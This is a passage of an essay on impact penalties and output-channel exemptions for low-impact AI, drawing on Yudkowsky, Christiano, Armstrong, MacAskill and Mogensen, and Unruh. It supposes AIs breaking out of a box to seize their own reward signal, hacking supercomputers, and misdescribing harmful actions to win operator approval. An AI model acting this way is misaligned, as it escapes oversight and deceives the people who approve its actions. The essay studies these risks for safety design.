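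An exempt output channel holds up somewhat better than the exemption in the pink-car example, because it exempts only the effects of what the AI sends through a wire. If the AI mixes the replicating paint itself, all the paint's effects count towards the penalty. To avoid that, the AI would have to send people a recipe and get them to make the paint. The pink-car objection is therefore weak against the comet AI, whose forty bits of output go straight to the motors of a laser and can't contain a recipe. It is much stronger against an AI that writes essays, since a few pages of text can contain one.

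### Yudkowsky's question

In 2012 Yudkowsky asked whether the impact penalty made Christiano's design, in which people read a small register after an hour, any safer. He described a simpler design that gives the AI a goal that concerns only the next hour, limits its output to N bits, and blows up the rest of the computer afterwards. He asked for a case in which this design would fail and Christiano's would succeed. As far as he could tell, none of the supposed safety came from measuring impact.

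Christiano described a case in which people tell the AI to maximize the chance of some event within the hour, which they intend to use as its reward signal. The simpler machine might break out of the box, kill everybody and produce the signal itself. Its goal covers only that hour, but an hour might be enough. Christiano's design would penalize the break-out. Wedrifid added a less dramatic case, in which the AI hacks into a few supercomputers during the hour to get more processing power.

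Christiano described the penalty as just a formal way of saying "stay in the box", and said he had continued the argument only to show that butterfly effects were not an objection to the penalty.

His reply answers Yudkowsky's challenge, because the penalty matters whenever the AI might find a way out of the box before the time is up. But both cases concern what the AI does outside the box, not what it writes, and about the message, Yudkowsky's suspicion was correct. The penalty doesn't distinguish between plans that differ only in the message, whether because the message is exempt or because nobody reads it until the hour is over. Only the AI's goal or the limit of N bits can keep it from choosing the worse message.

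Armstrong's unconfined comet AI relies on the penalty much more. Its original goal is to save all humans, so without the penalty it would have good reason to leave the room. The penalty still gives it a strong reason to stay when its output is exempt. But even in this design, the coordinates are fairly safe only because they are short and the crew uses them just for aiming.

### If every act harms somebody

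The exemption might look less arbitrary if ordinary morality needed a similar one. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that widely held moral principles, applied consistently, forbid almost everything people do.

"The Paralysis Argument" starts from two principles: reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and stronger than reasons to provide benefits of the same size. It then adds that small delays change who is conceived. If a drive to the supermarket holds up enough other drivers, somebody is born who would otherwise never have existed. That person, and everyone whose existence depends on hers, will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. The driver can be confident that somebody will die as a result of her trip, though she can't know who.

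To show what follows, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills somebody, and you get a dollar for rolling. Most people who accept the two principles would say that you should leave the dice alone. Suppose that both results are equally likely and that a killing counts k times as heavily as a rescue. The expected value of a roll is then

½ × 1 − ½ × k

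This is negative whenever k is more than 1, and a dollar doesn't make up for it. Driving to the supermarket is like rolling the dice many times. If the drive eventually leads to 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others, and k is only 1.1, the total is 1,000 − 1,100, or −100, which the benefit of getting groceries doesn't outweigh. The safest course is therefore to do nothing, which MacAskill and Mogensen regard as absurd.

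An AI that stays silent because every answer gets the maximum penalty is in much the same position. In both cases, staying still or silent counts as harmless by default, while every other option is judged by consequences that nobody can trace, and good consequences don't cancel bad ones. MacAskill and Mogensen also think chaos theory is a distraction in this debate, because small causes can have large effects in systems that aren't chaotic, and chaotic systems can be quite stable on a large scale.

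Staying still can also do harm. In an example that MacAskill and Mogensen take from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of somebody who can't breathe under your weight. If you don't move, you kill her. An AI that stops answering halfway through guiding an operation might be in a similar position.

### Do the replies carry over?

One reply is that such harms are too remote to count. Unruh agrees that people aren't answerable for everything that follows from their acts, but she doesn't think this solves the problem. She imagines somebody who can tip an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will turn poisonous one day. That person has a strong reason not to do it, even without knowing who will drink the water or when. The same is true if the person would be ordering somebody else to tip it in.

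Unruh's own solution is to assess each person's risk before the act. Suppose a rock lies on the rail of a motorway bridge and will probably fall. Ann swaps it for an identical rock that is equally likely to fall, but probably at a different moment. If it kills a driver, Ann has caused the death. But she hasn't raised any driver's risk, and her act is much easier to justify than putting a rock on an empty rail. Unruh argues that driving to the supermarket is like swapping the rocks, because for any future person the drive is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one.

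This is the same idea as comparing the AI's forecasts instead of the worlds themselves, and it carries over very well. But it only removes the effects that nobody can foresee, and designers can remove those without an exemption. A useful answer has effects that the AI can foresee. For example, an AI that recommends buying a share can predict that the seller will miss out on a profit, so it can tell who gains and who loses from its advice.

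Builders might then defend the exemption by arguing that everybody can expect to gain on balance from the AI's answers. An example that MacAskill and Mogensen adapt from the philosopher Frances Kamm counts against this. A town considers buying an ambulance with an on-board AI. If the ambulance is rushing several patients to hospital and a pedestrian is in the way, the AI prevents it from braking. Everybody in town has a better chance of survival with the ambulance, since anyone is more likely to be a patient than the pedestrian. Yet most people would say the town shouldn't buy it.

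Unruh accepts that verdict. She argues that a rule against harm should be based on whether an act makes a particular kind of harm more likely, without subtracting the act's benefits. By this standard, a town that bought an oracle would need to know whether the oracle would harm some readers whenever that improved its results, as well as that its answers do good on average.

MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is to accept that people may act if they are trying to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. They admit that this makes morality extremely demanding. An AI held to this standard would have to judge every answer by its effect on the whole future, and to do that it would need the full account of human values that a low-impact design was meant to avoid needing.

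The reply to the paralysis argument that most resembles the exemption is that harm doesn't count if it passes through other people's free decisions. MacAskill and Mogensen don't accept this reply, and neither does Unruh. The paralysis argument is good evidence that no workable rule can count every effect of an act, but it doesn't support leaving out the effects that pass through a reader.

### Four machines

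How much these objections matter for a given machine depends on whether its designers can define what counts as output without judging which effects are good, whether the penalty still prevents anything the AI might plausibly do, and whether something besides the penalty guards the output channel.

| Machine | Boundary without value judgements? | What the penalty still prevents | What guards the channel |
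|---|---|---|---|
| AI that aims the comet laser | Yes, the numbers on one wire | Escape, sabotage, hidden machinery | Limits on where the laser can point |
| Yes-or-no oracle | Yes, if timing and silence tell people nothing | Escape, sabotage, hidden machinery | The choice of question |
| Chat assistant without tools | Yes, the text on the user's screen | Escape, theft of computing power | Training, filters, the user's judgement |
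| Agent with tools | No, if it has to act on the user's behalf | Almost nothing or nearly everything, depending on what is exempt | Permissions, spending limits, human approval |

The comet laser is the best case for the exemption. Astronomers already know roughly where the comet is, and need the AI only for precision. If they know each angle to within about a thousandth of its range, they have settled 10 of the 20 bits that specify it. Engineers can fit the laser with stops that keep it pointing at that patch of sky. The AI can still choose among about a million aims, but none of them points at a city. Most would miss the comet, leaving the planet no worse off than if the AI had never been turned on. The engineers would still have to worry about aims that break up the comet badly, such as one that surrounds the Earth with dust.

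These stops work because the question is so narrow. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* suggested that some questions may have no safe range of answers, and offered a possible example, how to build a laser on the moon and aim it within twelve months. The comet and the purpose are the same, but the answer would be a long engineering plan, and no mechanical stop could limit what people might build from it.

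A yes-or-no oracle has an even smaller output, provided that the output really is one bit. If the oracle can choose in which of 1,024 seconds to reply, it has 2,048 possible messages, or 11 bits. If it can also decline to reply, silence is another message, which might alarm people. The designers can fix this with a device that releases the answer at a set time and substitutes a random bit if the oracle hasn't given one. The penalty then guards against escape, and people have to protect themselves from the answer by asking only questions they would be willing to decide by a coin toss.

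The boundary is still easy to draw for a chat assistant, since the output is whatever appears on the user's screen. The penalty would discourage the assistant from copying itself to another computer or stealing processing power, which has some value. But an assistant without tools affects the world mainly through what it writes. A 300-word reply carries about 1,800 bits, and a popular service sends far too many replies for people to check each one before it is sent. The guarantee would be true, but it wouldn't cover most of the harm the assistant could do, so the assistant's safety would depend almost entirely on training, filters and its users' good sense.

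An agent with tools brings back the pink-car problem in full. If a user asks an agent to pay her suppliers, exempting only its final reply isn't enough, because the payments are the point of the task and happen before the reply. Exempting every command would leave the penalty covering almost nothing, but without any exemption, a penalty strong enough to prevent serious damage may also stop the agent from paying anyone. The designers could exempt only the effects the user wanted, but somebody would have to specify them, because an impact measure gives similar scores to a payment to the right supplier and a payment to a fraudster.

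Arbital suggests a more modest use for an impact measure if the problem of permitted consequences can't be solved without value judgements. The measure could list a plan's largest effects in order of size, rather than subtract a penalty, and the operators could decide which to allow. In the supplier example, the list might show forty expected payments and the deletion of a year's accounts, and the user would approve the payments and ask about the deletion. Because the user judges each effect herself, the designers don't need a general exemption.

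This only works if the measure reliably finds every large effect, so designers would still have to solve most of the problems of defining impact. The AI must also have no stake in the user's approval. An AI that benefited from her approval would have a reason to look for harmful effects she would mistake for harmless ones, or to describe deleting her accounts as routine maintenance.
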